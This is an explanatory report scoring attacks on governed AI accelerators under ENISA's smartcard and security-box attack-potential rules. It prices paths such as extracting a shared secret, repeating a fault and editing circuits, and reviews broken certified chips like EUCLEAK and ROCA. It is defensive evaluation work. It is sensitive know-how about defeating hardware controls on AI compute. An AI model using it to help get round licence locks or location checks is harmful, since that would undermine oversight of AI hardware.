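An accredited Common Criteria laboratory looks for ways to attack the product and scores each one by the effort it would take. FIPS laboratories do not score attacks. The attack with the lowest score determines the product's rating. The highest level of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.5, requires resistance to attackers with high attack potential. For a smartcard chip, that means every attack must score at least 31 points.

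ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scoring rules for chips in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The rules draw on the smartcard industry's experience and replace the points table in the general Common Criteria method. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 binding for evaluations that began on or after 29 December 2025, while evaluations already under way could keep the previous version. ENISA's web page for the rules, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2 as the applicable version. The main change concerned access to a developer's most closely guarded information, so scores under the two versions should be comparable.

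### Identification and exploitation

Evaluators score identification (finding an attack) and exploitation (repeating it) separately. Identification includes preparation such as building test equipment, and ENISA assumes it also produces a script with step-by-step instructions for the attack. Evaluators score exploitation as if a different attacker then followed the script, and they often estimate this phase without carrying it out.

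The general Common Criteria method doesn't separate the phase of finding an attack from the phase of repeating it. Smartcard users needed the distinction because repeating an attack can be much easier than inventing it, particularly once someone has published the script. ENISA concedes that it is a worst-case assumption that attackers share their methods fully, since rival criminal groups may keep theirs to themselves. The assumption is realistic for a state with 100,000 accelerators, though, because the team that finds the attack and the teams that repeat it work for the same employer.

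Evaluators add the identification and exploitation scores because an attacker has to complete both phases. For governed chips, an estimator needs both subtotals as well as the total. An attack that scores 22 for identification and 9 for exploitation has the same total as one that scores 15 and 16, but the first would probably be easier to repeat across a large fleet.

Shared secrets are an exception. If, during identification, the attacker extracts a master key that all the products share, evaluators award no points for exploitation, because the script already contains the key.

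### Points for each factor

Evaluators score the attack path as a whole, even if it has several steps. They don't score each step and add up the results.

| Factor | Rating | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (by exception) | 6 | 10 |
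| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
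| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not required | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

The points for elapsed time hardly increase after the first month. A laboratory can use the "over four months" row only if its measurements support the extrapolation. A two-year search for the right circuit edit would therefore earn at most one point more than a five-week search, so the score is a poor measure of time-to-break. The general method gives time much more weight. Under that method, an attack that takes over six months earns 19 points for time, according to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a set of slides from an industry body for secure-chip standards.

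On the expertise scale, a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings described in a manual. An expert can also invent attacks or adapt them to a new target. Operating a focused ion beam counts as expert work even when the attack is well known and simple. Evaluators assign the "multiple experts" level only if the attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as reverse engineering and fault injection.

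Points for knowledge depend on how well the developer protects the information the attacker needs. Restricted information leaves the company only under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays with particular teams, and critical information with teams that strictly need it. Only a few individuals know critical+ information, and extracting it would take so much effort that someone would probably notice. Points for sensitive or critical information require an audit of the developer's sites. These points would be a poor measure of the difficulty for a state that had helped design the chip, as it might have in the treaty scenario.

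Samples are the chips the attacker needs. An attack may need many because it rarely succeeds, destroys chips, or requires combining information from several. If the vendor counts the package as part of the product's security and the package is hard to remove, evaluators can add up to two points for identification and up to four for exploitation.

Equipment ratings depend mainly on what each machine costs to buy, new or refurbished. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment between €10,000 and €200,000, and bespoke equipment more than that. A workstation for causing voltage faults is standard. One for electromagnetic faults is specialised, as is a low-end focused ion beam, while a high-end focused ion beam is bespoke. ENISA lets evaluators reconsider a bespoke rating if the attacker could rent the machine, as attackers can with focused ion beams. Equipment also counts as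 bespoke if separate steps of an attack need clearly different specialised test benches.

Open samples are chips that let evaluators run their own test software or switch off some of the protections. Evaluators may also get samples with known secrets, so they can tell when an attack has recovered the right key. Both can save months of work. When evaluators use either kind, they score the attack twice, with and without the samples, and normally use the lower total. The points for using the samples depend on how closely the developer guards them, because a real attacker might steal one or bribe someone for it.

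An attacker might also be able to buy a substitute. ENISA warns about "sibling products", which share features with the certified product but have fewer protections switched on. This could be a problem for governed accelerators if the maker sold an ungoverned version of the same chip in another market, because attackers could practise on it.

### When an attack is not practical

Evaluators rate an attack "not practical" if the attacker couldn't complete it in time for it to be useful. They can also give this rating because of the number of samples or the information the attack requires. A "not practical" rating on any factor gives the whole attack a High rating, whatever the other points add up to.

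ENISA gives two examples to show how the time limit depends on the situation. In the first, each card has its own key, and the operator deactivates that key within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. In the second, the cards contain system-wide keys, and an attack could still be worthwhile after a year. Path A of the running example resembles the second case, since the shared secret is useful for as long as the chips accept it.

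ENISA recommends setting the limit for the specific attack scenario. Where evaluators need a general limit, it suggests three to five years, which is roughly how long a generation of smartcards lasts. This is also close to the useful life of an AI accelerator.

The limits on samples depend on n, the estimated number of products the maker will build:

identification: the lower of 2,000 and n / (1 + (log n)²)

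exploitation: the lower of 500 and n / (1 + (log n)³)

The logarithm is base 10, and results are rounded down. With 20,000 products, an attack stops being practical at 1,025 samples for identification or 248 for exploitation. With 100,000 or more products, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply.

The identification limit is too low for the holder in the running example. Ruining 2,000 chips while developing an attack would use up only 2% of the fleet, and the holder might accept that to free the other 98,000. Yet evaluators would call the attack not practical and rate it High. The exploitation limit is more sensible, because an attack that needed 500 chips to unlock one more would be useless to anyone who wanted computing power.

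### Scoring the three paths

The total determines which attackers the product resists:

| Total points | The product resists attackers of |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic attack potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential |
| 31 and above | High attack potential |

The scores below for path A (the shared secret), path B (the repeated fault) and path C (the repeated circuit edit) assume that the attacker has only public information and no open samples. They also assume that extracting the secret on path A takes the same kind of laboratory work as finding the edit on path C.

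| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | | | |
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Over a month: 5 | Over a month: 5 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 7 | Expert: 5 | Multiple experts: 7 |
| Samples | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 | Under 30: 1 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Specialised: 3 | Bespoke: 5 |
| Subtotal | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| **Exploitation** | | | |
| Elapsed time | 0 | Under a day: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
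| Expertise | 0 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 4 |
| Samples | 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Subtotal | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| **Total** | **18** | **22** | **32** |

Path A has the lowest total, so it sets the rating for the accelerator. Its 18 points fall in the Basic band. However, ENISA notes that an attack using bespoke equipment should lead to at least a Moderate rating, and doesn't explain how to reconcile that with a total this low. A certification body might therefore rate path A Moderate, but the accelerator would fail AVA_VAN.5 either way.

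If the chip stored only a public key, path A would disappear and path B would be the easiest attack, but its 22 points would still be too few. If the chip also prevented the fault that path B relies on, path C would be the easiest attack left, and the product would pass at the top level with one point to spare.

A single change in judgement could reverse that pass. If the attack needed only one kind of expert for identification, path C would score 30 and the rating would drop to Moderate. If a low-end focused ion beam were enough, the equipment would count as specialised in both phases and the total would be 28. Path B's score also assumes an electromagnetic or similarly expensive test bench. If a standard voltage-fault workstation were enough, the total would fall from 22 to 18.

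Scores can also fall after certification. When a certification body decides that a new type of attack has become mature, evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which the EU rules are based, national certification bodies are expected to agree on when this happens. Path C has 12 identification points for time and expertise, and losing two of them would take it below High. The European Commission provides for reassessing an unchanged product when the threats change. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

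Even an accurate score covers only one repetition of the attack. Path C's 14 exploitation points rate the work of attacking one more accelerator, and they would be the same whether the holder had ten chips or 100,000.

### Three person-months of testing

Testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months, according to ENISA. The figure varies with the chip's complexity and assumes that the laboratory has already analysed the product for possible vulnerabilities. When a developer adds software to a chip that already has a certificate, testing the combination takes between one and three person-months. A laboratory can depart from these figures if it gives the certification body a reason. A security function spread across thousands of places on an accelerator would be a good reason.

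An evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so the laboratory often has to estimate how long the full attack would take. For example, it might recover a few bytes of a key and estimate how long the rest would take. It doesn't have to finish the attack if the partial result shows that a real attacker could. A developer who disputes a well-supported extrapolation can force extra tests, which the laboratory has to do in addition to all its planned work.

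The laboratory explains its scores in a technical report, and the developer can challenge them before certification. The laboratory, the developer and the certification body then discuss the result. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. Developers benefit from a higher score. Path C is only one point above the threshold, so a disagreement about whether the attack needs one kind of expert or two could determine whether the chip is certified.

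### The separate tables for security boxes

The EU has one set of rules for smartcards and another for larger equipment, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). Which set applies to a governed chip would depend on where its protection is. The European Commission lists secure subsystems built into larger chips under smartcards and similar devices, and a draft European standard, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), also uses the smartcard documents for them. The smartcard rules would therefore probably apply to a licence-checking block inside an accelerator. A server board in a sealed enclosure is more like the payment terminals and hardware security modules (devices that store and use cryptographic keys) that the Commission lists under security boxes.

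O'Donoghue thinks evaluators already use the smartcard method beyond its intended uses because few established alternatives exist. Smartcards often protect shared keys, whereas many larger chips have individual ones. Larger chips also tend to be connected to networks, which makes remote attacks more important and patching easier. The method also hardly considers attacks that combine several vulnerabilities. These objections apply only partly to governed chips, because their holders physically possess them and may refuse patches. The method's emphasis on physical attacks is therefore less of a drawback.

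The security-box tables use the same points for equipment but differ on everything else:

| Factor | Rating | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to a day | 1 | 2 |
| | Up to a week | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to a month | 3 | 4 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 1 | 1 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 |
| | Multiple experts | 5 | 6 |
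| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 3 | 4 |
| Samples | Non-functional | 1 | 1 |
| | Functional, but without real keys | 2 | 2 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy (under an hour) | 1 | 1 |
| | Moderate (under a day) | 2 | 3 |
| | Difficult (a week or more) | 4 | 5 |

The Basic rating starts at 14 points, Enhanced-Basic at 16, Moderate at 25 and High at 35. Time is measured in hours of work, with 8 hours to a day, 40 to a week and 180 to a month. If a machine runs unattended, evaluators count a third of its running time. The window of opportunity reflects the risk that someone notices the attacker at work. The holder of a governed chip has unlimited access, so this factor adds no points.

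There is no separate factor for open samples. Focused ion beams are also rated lower, because evaluators class them all as specialised, including the high-end ones that count as bespoke for smartcards.

The biggest difference is in the scoring of samples. Evaluators multiply the points for a sample by 1.5 if the attacker needs two, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten, and by 5 for more than ten. Eleven fully operational devices are therefore worth 20 points, compared with one point for the same number of smartcards in the identification phase.

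Suppose the bespoke machine on paths A and C is a focused ion beam, and the holder uses fully operational accelerators throughout. Identification takes more than ten accelerators on paths A and C, but only one on path B. Repeating path B or C takes one accelerator each time, and path A again scores no points for exploitation.

| | Smartcard total | Security-box total | Security-box total without sample points |
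|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 18 (Basic) | 33 (Moderate) | 13 |
| Path B | 22 (Enhanced-Basic) | 25 (Moderate) | 17 |
| Path C | 32 (High) | 47 (High) | 23 |

The two methods rank different attacks as easiest. Under the smartcard rules, the easiest is the attack on the shared secret, which would open the whole fleet. Under the security-box rules, it is the fault on path B, because path A is given 20 points for ruining chips that the holder already owns. ENISA expects most attacks on payment terminals to need just one or two samples during identification, so the multiplier probably makes little difference there. For a holder with 100,000 accelerators, the multiplier makes the most dangerous of the three attacks look harder than it is.

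The last column excludes the points for samples. This restores the order of the smartcard scores, and none of the totals comes close to the 35 points needed for High. The totals are not official ratings, because the bands assume that sample points are included.

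## Converting a rating into money, and why ratings stop short of states

ENISA's scoring rules do not convert points into money. They sort equipment by purchase price, but state that this is not the cost of an attack. Path C (the repeated circuit edit) scored 32 points, which puts it in the High band. To price it, an estimator has to work out what kind of project would earn that score and how much that project would cost.

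### Pricing path C

Path C's score describes experts in at least two fields who work for over a month, use 10 to 29 accelerators and need a machine that costs more than €200,000. The smallest project that fits this score is two people working for five weeks. A more realistic one might take four experts half a year.

Several of the prices are assumptions. Each expert costs €5,000 a week including overheads, or €260,000 a year. That is generous compared with RAND's budget for a standard state operation, which works out at $100,000 a person. Each accelerator costs €30,000 to replace, and a high-end focused ion beam costs €1 million. The half-year project also includes €200,000 of supporting equipment, which adds nothing to the score because evaluators normally count only the highest class of equipment used. A dollar counts as a euro throughout.

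The price of renting a focused ion beam is better documented. With an operator, outside customers pay $194 an hour according to Virginia Tech's *Instrument Rates* and $280 according to the University of New Mexico's *Laboratory Rates*. WPI, a university in Massachusetts, charges $500. These are general laboratory instruments, but a NIST price list archived in 2013, the *Nanofab Usage Fee Schedule*, includes circuit editing among the uses of two machines, at what appear to be hourly fees of $325 and $254. The estimate below uses the highest of these prices, $500, for 500 hours.

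| | Smallest project that fits | Half a year, renting | Half a year, buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | €50,000 | €520,000 | €520,000 |
| Focused ion beam | €200,000 | €250,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Supporting equipment | – | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Accelerators used (10, 20 and 20) | €300,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Repeating the edit once | €5,000 | €25,000 | €5,000 |
| **Total** | **€555,000** | **€1,595,000** | **€2,325,000** |

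The last item is included because the score covers one repetition of the attack. It assumes a week's work by one expert, plus 40 hours of machine time if the attacker rents the machine. None of the totals includes the cost of breaking the protection on the rest of the fleet.

The holder in the running example already owns the accelerators. Excluding their price, the half-year project costs about €1 million with a rented machine and €1.7 million with a purchased one. The chip might also lose its High rating if the machine is easy to rent, since evaluators might then class the machine as specialised.

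These sums are small for a state. The €1.6 million total is about 16% of the $10 million RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution (OC4), and 0.16% of the $1 billion for a top-priority one (OC5). The project takes two of the hundred person-years available to an OC4 operation. Even a cybercrime syndicate with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could just about afford the rented version if it already had the chips.

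These figures are roughly the least that an attack with this rating could cost, not a forecast of the cost of editing a leading-edge accelerator. That could be far more expensive, because the circuits are much finer than a smartcard's and the licence check might be spread over thousands of blocks. The rating also covers only the attacks that the laboratory knew about, so it would not reflect a cheaper one that nobody had thought of.

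### Why the scale runs out

Suppose instead that the edit takes 40 experts two years and requires a €10 million machine. With the same 20 accelerators and supporting equipment, the project costs about €32 million, or 14 to 20 times as much as the half-year versions. It would still score at most 33 points, which a half-year project could also score if the laboratory could justify using the "over four months" row for it.

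The score barely changes because the top row for each factor has no upper limit. The highest step for time begins at four months. "Multiple experts" depends on the number of fields of expertise, so two specialists from different fields add as many points as two hundred. A machine counts as bespoke once it costs more than €200,000, whether the price is €250,000 or €10 million. Needing several different bespoke machines adds two more points in each phase, and there is no step above that.

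Part of the reason is that a laboratory has only about three months to test a chip and can't easily tell a five-month attack from a five-year one. An earlier version of the table limited its top step to attacks of one to three months. According to Merle's slides *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, presented on behalf of the industry group that developed the table, a revision removed the limit because the attacker's time matters, not the evaluator's.

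The bands reach their limit even sooner than the rows do. An attack that earned the most points available for every factor would score 76, before any extra points for a difficult package, but every score from 31 upwards is rated "High". An attack also counts as High if any factor is "not practical", so the same label covers a €555,000 project and an attack that nobody could carry out in time. The threshold was already 31 in Merle's slides, which predate the group's work on version 3 of the Common Criteria. The threshold is a pass mark, so evaluators don't need to measure how far above it a product is.

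The points don't work as units of cost below the threshold either, because they are ordinal. They rank attacks without measuring the distance between them. In the identification phase, standard equipment earns one point and specialised equipment three, but the specialised equipment might cost twenty times as much, at €180,000 compared with €9,000.

An attacker's total cost is the sum of its expenses, but the points don't reflect how much each expense contributes to that total. An extra point therefore doesn't multiply the cost by a fixed amount, as it would on a logarithmic scale. For example, moving from specialised to bespoke equipment always adds two points for identification, but it might double the cost of a small project or make almost no difference to one that employs 40 people.

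An estimator can therefore start a budget from the ratings for time, skills and equipment, but should not multiply the total score by a price per point.

### What a state has that the tables do not price

A state may know techniques that the laboratory doesn't. ENISA's catalogue of attacks comes from chip makers, laboratories and certification bodies, and reflects what they know at the time. By RAND's definition, a top-priority operation has expertise years ahead of public knowledge. A secret technique could make path C much quicker, or provide a path that no laboratory has scored.

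An attack's rating goes up if it requires secret design data, but a state may already have that data. Suppose an attack scores 25 points before counting the critical design information it needs. That information adds six points for identification, which brings the total to 31 and raises the rating from Moderate to High. If a state's intelligence service stole the files years ago, the state only has to carry out the 25-point attack.

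A state may also have people inside the supply chain. ENISA counts subcontractors, such as the firm that makes the masks for printing the circuit, as part of the developer's organisation, so the evaluation covers their security. An audit can check their locks and access controls, but it is much less likely to discover that a government has ordered a supplier to cooperate. Ansari considers a backdoor a more serious danger than chip-by-chip editing, and one could be inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing.

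The "multiple bespoke" rating refers to different types of machine used in separate steps, so an attacker with 50 identical focused ion beams scores the same as an attacker with one. For someone holding 100,000 accelerators, 50 machines could cut the time for the repeated work by a factor of almost 50, if there were enough operators.

Criminals have trouble finding machines and operators. Chip makers control most of the second-hand market for advanced tools, according to ENISA, and few people have the experience to use them well. These obstacles matter much less to a state with its own chip industry or national laboratories.

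A state also faces little risk of prosecution. RAND includes legal cover among the resources of a top-priority operation. For a state working openly on its own territory, the expected fine in Schechter and Smith's formula is close to zero.

### The judgement on current enclosures

Petrie and Aarne think states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, but they offer no test or cost calculation to support this. They acknowledge that the public literature suggests doing so is very difficult, and their reasons for caution are general. Makers of secure hardware commonly rely on keeping their designs secret, and Petrie and Aarne think attackers have more of an advantage in hardware security than in cryptography. They also mention rumours of US government projects with better defences than anything on the market, so the public evidence may understate what both attackers and defenders can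 do.

For a large fleet, the marginal cost per device matters more than whether a state can open one enclosure, and they find that cost difficult to estimate. If an OC5 operation spent its entire $1 billion attacking 100,000 accelerators, it would have $10,000 for each. A method that cost $1,000 a chip would be well within that budget, but one that cost $100,000 would exceed it tenfold. Ansari doubts that even a state could afford chip-by-chip attacks, but gives no calculation either. The two views are compatible, because a state might be able to defeat any one chip but not afford to defeat them all.

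Petrie and Aarne estimate that a third party could develop a working version of flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. The plan behind this estimate aims for a tamper-evident enclosure. They suggest that an enclosure able to withstand an openly hostile state might need a separate project, and that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible.

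### Who claims to protect against states

ENISA defines the High band by a score, not by type of attacker, so a High rating implies nothing about states. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well FIPS level 4 devices would withstand state-backed attackers.

According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in April 2025 that confidential computing on its AI chips already on the market was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Confidential computing protects data while the chip is processing it, and Ansari notes that such tampering is generally outside its scope. A licence lock that relied on these features would have the same limit.

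RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* comes closest to a positive claim. It proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained AI models against the most advanced states, but this protection is a design aim, not the result of an evaluation. Unlike the holder of a governed chip, the operator of such a facility is a defender, and can restrict who enters and which data leaves.

### The case for ratings

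Supporters of ratings could reply that critics fault them for failing to do something they were never meant to do. According to Merle, the industry group's goals are a common understanding of evaluation practice and comparable results, and a product at the highest level must be "resistant to known attacks". He also observes that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly, which is a good reason to test for them even when the most worrying attacker is a state.

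The tests are fairly thorough. ENISA requires laboratories to consider at least every attack in its catalogue for each product. The catalogue includes physical attacks, ways around sensors, induced faults, leaks through power use or radio emissions, misuse of test features, weak random numbers and software flaws. Laboratories don't have to carry out every attack, but the certification body must agree to their selection, and ENISA encourages them to look for new attacks. A vendor's own claim of security doesn't provide these checks.

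Ratings are also useful for comparing chips. If two accelerators have similar licence locks and the easiest known attack scores 22 on one and 32 on the other, a regulator has good reason to prefer the second, even without knowing what either attack would cost in euros. The comparison becomes unreliable when both scores are above 31, or when the lower-scoring attack is hard to repeat and the higher-scoring one is easy to repeat.

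Ansari argues that tamper resistance should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and should make attacks by states detectable. A High rating is some evidence that a chip achieves the first aim, because it means an accredited laboratory looked for cheap attacks and found none.

For the holder in the running example, that could matter more than the price of path C. Path B (the repeated fault) is quick to repeat but scored too low for AVA_VAN.5, so if the laboratory found it, the designers would have to fix it or go without the certificate. If they fixed it, a state would have to use a slower attack on each chip, unless it knew of an easier one that the laboratory had missed.

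## Checking certificates against certified products that were broken

A laboratory can make the designers fix path B (the repeated fault) only if it finds the fault. Researchers have broken some products that had passed evaluation, and these cases show what laboratories tend to miss.

The table covers six of them. ROCA, TPM-FAIL, Minerva and EUCLEAK are researchers' names for flaws in security chips, and Titan is a Google security key, a small device for logging in to accounts. A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip that holds keys for a computer. Most of the certificate counts come from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which used software to search the Common Criteria archive and link its products to known vulnerabilities.

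| Case | Certificate | Public break | What the attacker needed | Certificates affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 coprocessor | FIPS 140-1 level 4 | Early 2000s | Access to the host computer | None, since the flaw was outside their scope |
| ROCA (Infineon chips) | Common Criteria, 2012 and 2013 | 2017 | Public keys generated by the chip | 16, and 119 more that refer to them |
| TPM-FAIL (STMicroelectronics TPM) | Common Criteria, 2018, and FIPS 140-2 | 2019 | Precise timing of signatures | 6 |
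| Minerva (Athena smartcard) | Common Criteria, 2012, and FIPS 140-2 | 2019 | Precise timing of signatures | 2, and possibly 32 more |
| Titan (NXP chips) | Common Criteria with AVA_VAN.5, 2013 | 2021 | Physical access and radio-emission measurements | At least 11 |
| EUCLEAK (Infineon chips) | Common Criteria, mostly with AVA_VAN.5, from about 2010 | 2024 | Physical access and about €11,000 of equipment | About 80 |

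All six attacks extracted secrets, usually private keys for digital signatures. Extracting secrets from a governed chip would defeat location verification but not, by itself, a licence lock that stores only a public key. The attacks are therefore better evidence about mechanisms that report on a chip's use than about those that restrict it.

### Flaws outside the tested boundary

The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach FIPS level 4. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson recalls that he and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 but never worked out how to attack the hardware.

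The software was easier to break. Most owners ran an IBM banking application called CCA on the device, and Anderson and Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could extract PINs or keys by sending CCA a series of commands, without a chip laboratory. The FIPS certificate was still accurate because it covered only the hardware, but it did not assure banks that the device would protect their PINs.

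CCA's flaws came largely from the need to stay compatible with older devices. Visa also required new operations from time to time, which introduced new weaknesses into every maker's products. Governed chips could have the same problem. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG's rules to be updatable as AI and governance needs change, but each update would add software that the laboratory had not tested, so an estimator would have to ask who evaluates the updates.

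Other expensive security modules have failed in similar ways. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a Gemalto module using an emulator that came with its development kit. The flaw let them install their own firmware and extract all the module's secrets. The running example doesn't include an attack path through the licence software, but a real estimate would need one.

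The boundary of an evaluation can also leave out the hardware. Anderson mentions a smartcard with a Common Criteria level 6 evaluation that covered only its operating system, while the chip underneath had no real defences against probing. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network. They also report anecdotal evidence that some vendors deliberately narrow the scope, which is cheaper than fixing the product.

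### Certified parts reused in other products

Smartcard makers usually add their own software to a chip that already has a certificate. Under the Common Criteria, the test of the combination is a composite evaluation. According to *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of references between certificates, the German and Dutch certification bodies require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a chain of these certificates every 18 months.

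Minerva shows that a product can be insecure even when its own certificate and its component's certificate are both accurate. Atmel's cryptographic toolbox, certified in 2009, offered a secure set of functions and a fast set. Its documentation stated that the fast functions had no protection against power analysis. Athena built a smartcard on the toolbox and had it certified in 2012, but the card probably used the fast functions by mistake. Researchers broke the card in 2019 and identified the likely cause from the certification documents, which the card's evaluators could also have read.

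With ROCA, the reused component was itself faulty. A library that Infineon supplied with its chips generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and signature. Anyone who knew which statistical patterns to look for could recognise an affected chip from its public keys, without laboratory equipment. But the library was used in so many products that owners had trouble finding out whether theirs were affected.

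Estonia's national identity card was one of them. In June 2017, an affected Austrian health-service provider sent an incident memo to all EU members, but the memo named the company that had integrated the chip into a product, not Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the card. Even searching the certificates would have been difficult, because Estonia's card used a different certified chip from the products in the memo, and the two chips had only the library in common.

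A regulator responsible for several models of governed chip would therefore need a list of the libraries and circuit blocks in each one. If two accelerators shared a licence-checking block, their certificates would not be independent evidence of security. An attacker would also have reason to spend more on finding a flaw in the shared block, because the same work would defeat the protection on both models.

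### New techniques and short tests

Some breaks rely on techniques that did not exist when the product was designed. Anderson advised Actel in 2001 on the security of a programmable chip, and the designers blocked all the attacks they knew about. By 2009, his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov had read out its encryption keys from the faint light the chip gave off, using a detector sold to hobby astronomers. This example is about design rather than certification, but a laboratory evaluating the chip in 2001 would not have known about the attack either.

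Age was also a factor in the Titan case. The security firm NinjaLab broke the NXP chip in Google's key in 2021. Roche's *EUCLEAK*, a set of slides from the same firm, gives 2015 as the year that family of chips last received a certificate. NinjaLab had developed the attack on an NXP smartcard that used the same cryptography and was easier to control than the key. It found suitable cards partly by reading public certification reports. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists one of them as certified at AVA_VAN.5 in July 2013, with an expiry date of September 2019, so the certificate had expired by 2021. An accelerator certified at launch could likewise still be in use after its certificate expires.

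However, the novelty of the attack explains few of the cases in the table. Timing attacks were public knowledge by the late 1990s, yet TPM-FAIL used one against a chip certified only a year earlier, in 2018. EUCLEAK also relied on timing. The duration of one step in Infineon's signature calculation depended on a secret, and the protection the designers had added was too weak to hide it.

The attack takes a few minutes of measurement with an electromagnetic probe and an oscilloscope, then between an hour and a day of computing, according to Roche (2025), in a second set of slides also titled *EUCLEAK*. The attacker has to open the device but can leave the chip's package intact. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* gives the equipment cost as €11,000. The official description, reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), calls the equipment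 expensive, which may be true for a thief, but a state could easily afford it.

Finding the attack took much longer. Roche's timeline begins in 2022 and includes a failed first attempt. He succeeded only after fully reverse engineering the calculation. Yubico, which makes the affected YubiKey security keys, published its warning on 3 September 2024, so the project lasted up to 32 months. ENISA's guideline for testing a new chip is about three person-months.

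A short test budget would be a good explanation if there had been only one test. But Roche counts 18 affected chips with 77 certification reports between them, over at least 14 years. If each report had involved even one person-month of testing, the laboratories would have spent more than six person-years in total. And if each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 77 would miss it would have been

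0.95⁷⁷ ≈ 2%

The evaluations were probably not independent. Chance is a less likely explanation, though some flaw somewhere will always beat such odds, and EUCLEAK is famous because it did. The same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations, according to Janovsky and colleagues, and its methods and results are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Vendors also pay the laboratories, and Anderson thinks a sensible vendor will choose the least demanding one. None of this proves that anyone was careless with Infineon's library, but an estimator should not count the 77 reports as independent evidence.

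Scoring EUCLEAK on ENISA's current smartcard table shows how wrong the rating was. The lower score below assumes one field of expertise and standard equipment. The higher score assumes several fields, specialised equipment and a laboratory that could justify the longest time step. Both assume public information and fewer than ten samples.

| | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | | |
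| Elapsed time | 5 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 7 |
| Equipment | 1 | 3 |
| **Exploitation** | | |
| Elapsed time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 4 |
| Equipment | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **18** | **27** |

Even on the more generous assumptions, the chips were four points short of the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

Publication made the attack much easier to repeat. A client asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce it in late 2024, and Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the team succeeded in two weeks with equipment it had built in its own laboratory. Infineon had corrected the library by then, but keys already sold with the old firmware were still vulnerable. Roche lists corrected versions for Infineon's newer chip families but none for the oldest. His list of certificates issued after the disclosure marks nine AVA_VAN.5 chips "Vulnerable ECC Library", so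 the library version needs to be checked even when the certificate is recent.

ROCA, TPM-FAIL, Minerva and EUCLEAK all left the chip's package intact. Invasive attacks have also broken security chips, and the best known is Christopher Tarnovsky's 2010 attack on an Infineon chip. But the public record suggests that laboratories' more serious mistakes concern attacks like path B. Such attacks are also the easiest to repeat across a large fleet, which is why Petrie and Aarne make protection against non-invasive attacks a separate requirement for flexHEG.

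### Counting vulnerabilities in the certificate archive

Individual cases cannot show how common such failures are. Janovsky and colleagues found at least one known vulnerability in 88 of 1,631 active Common Criteria certificates (about 5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (about 7%). Most of the vulnerabilities (59%) became public after the product was certified.

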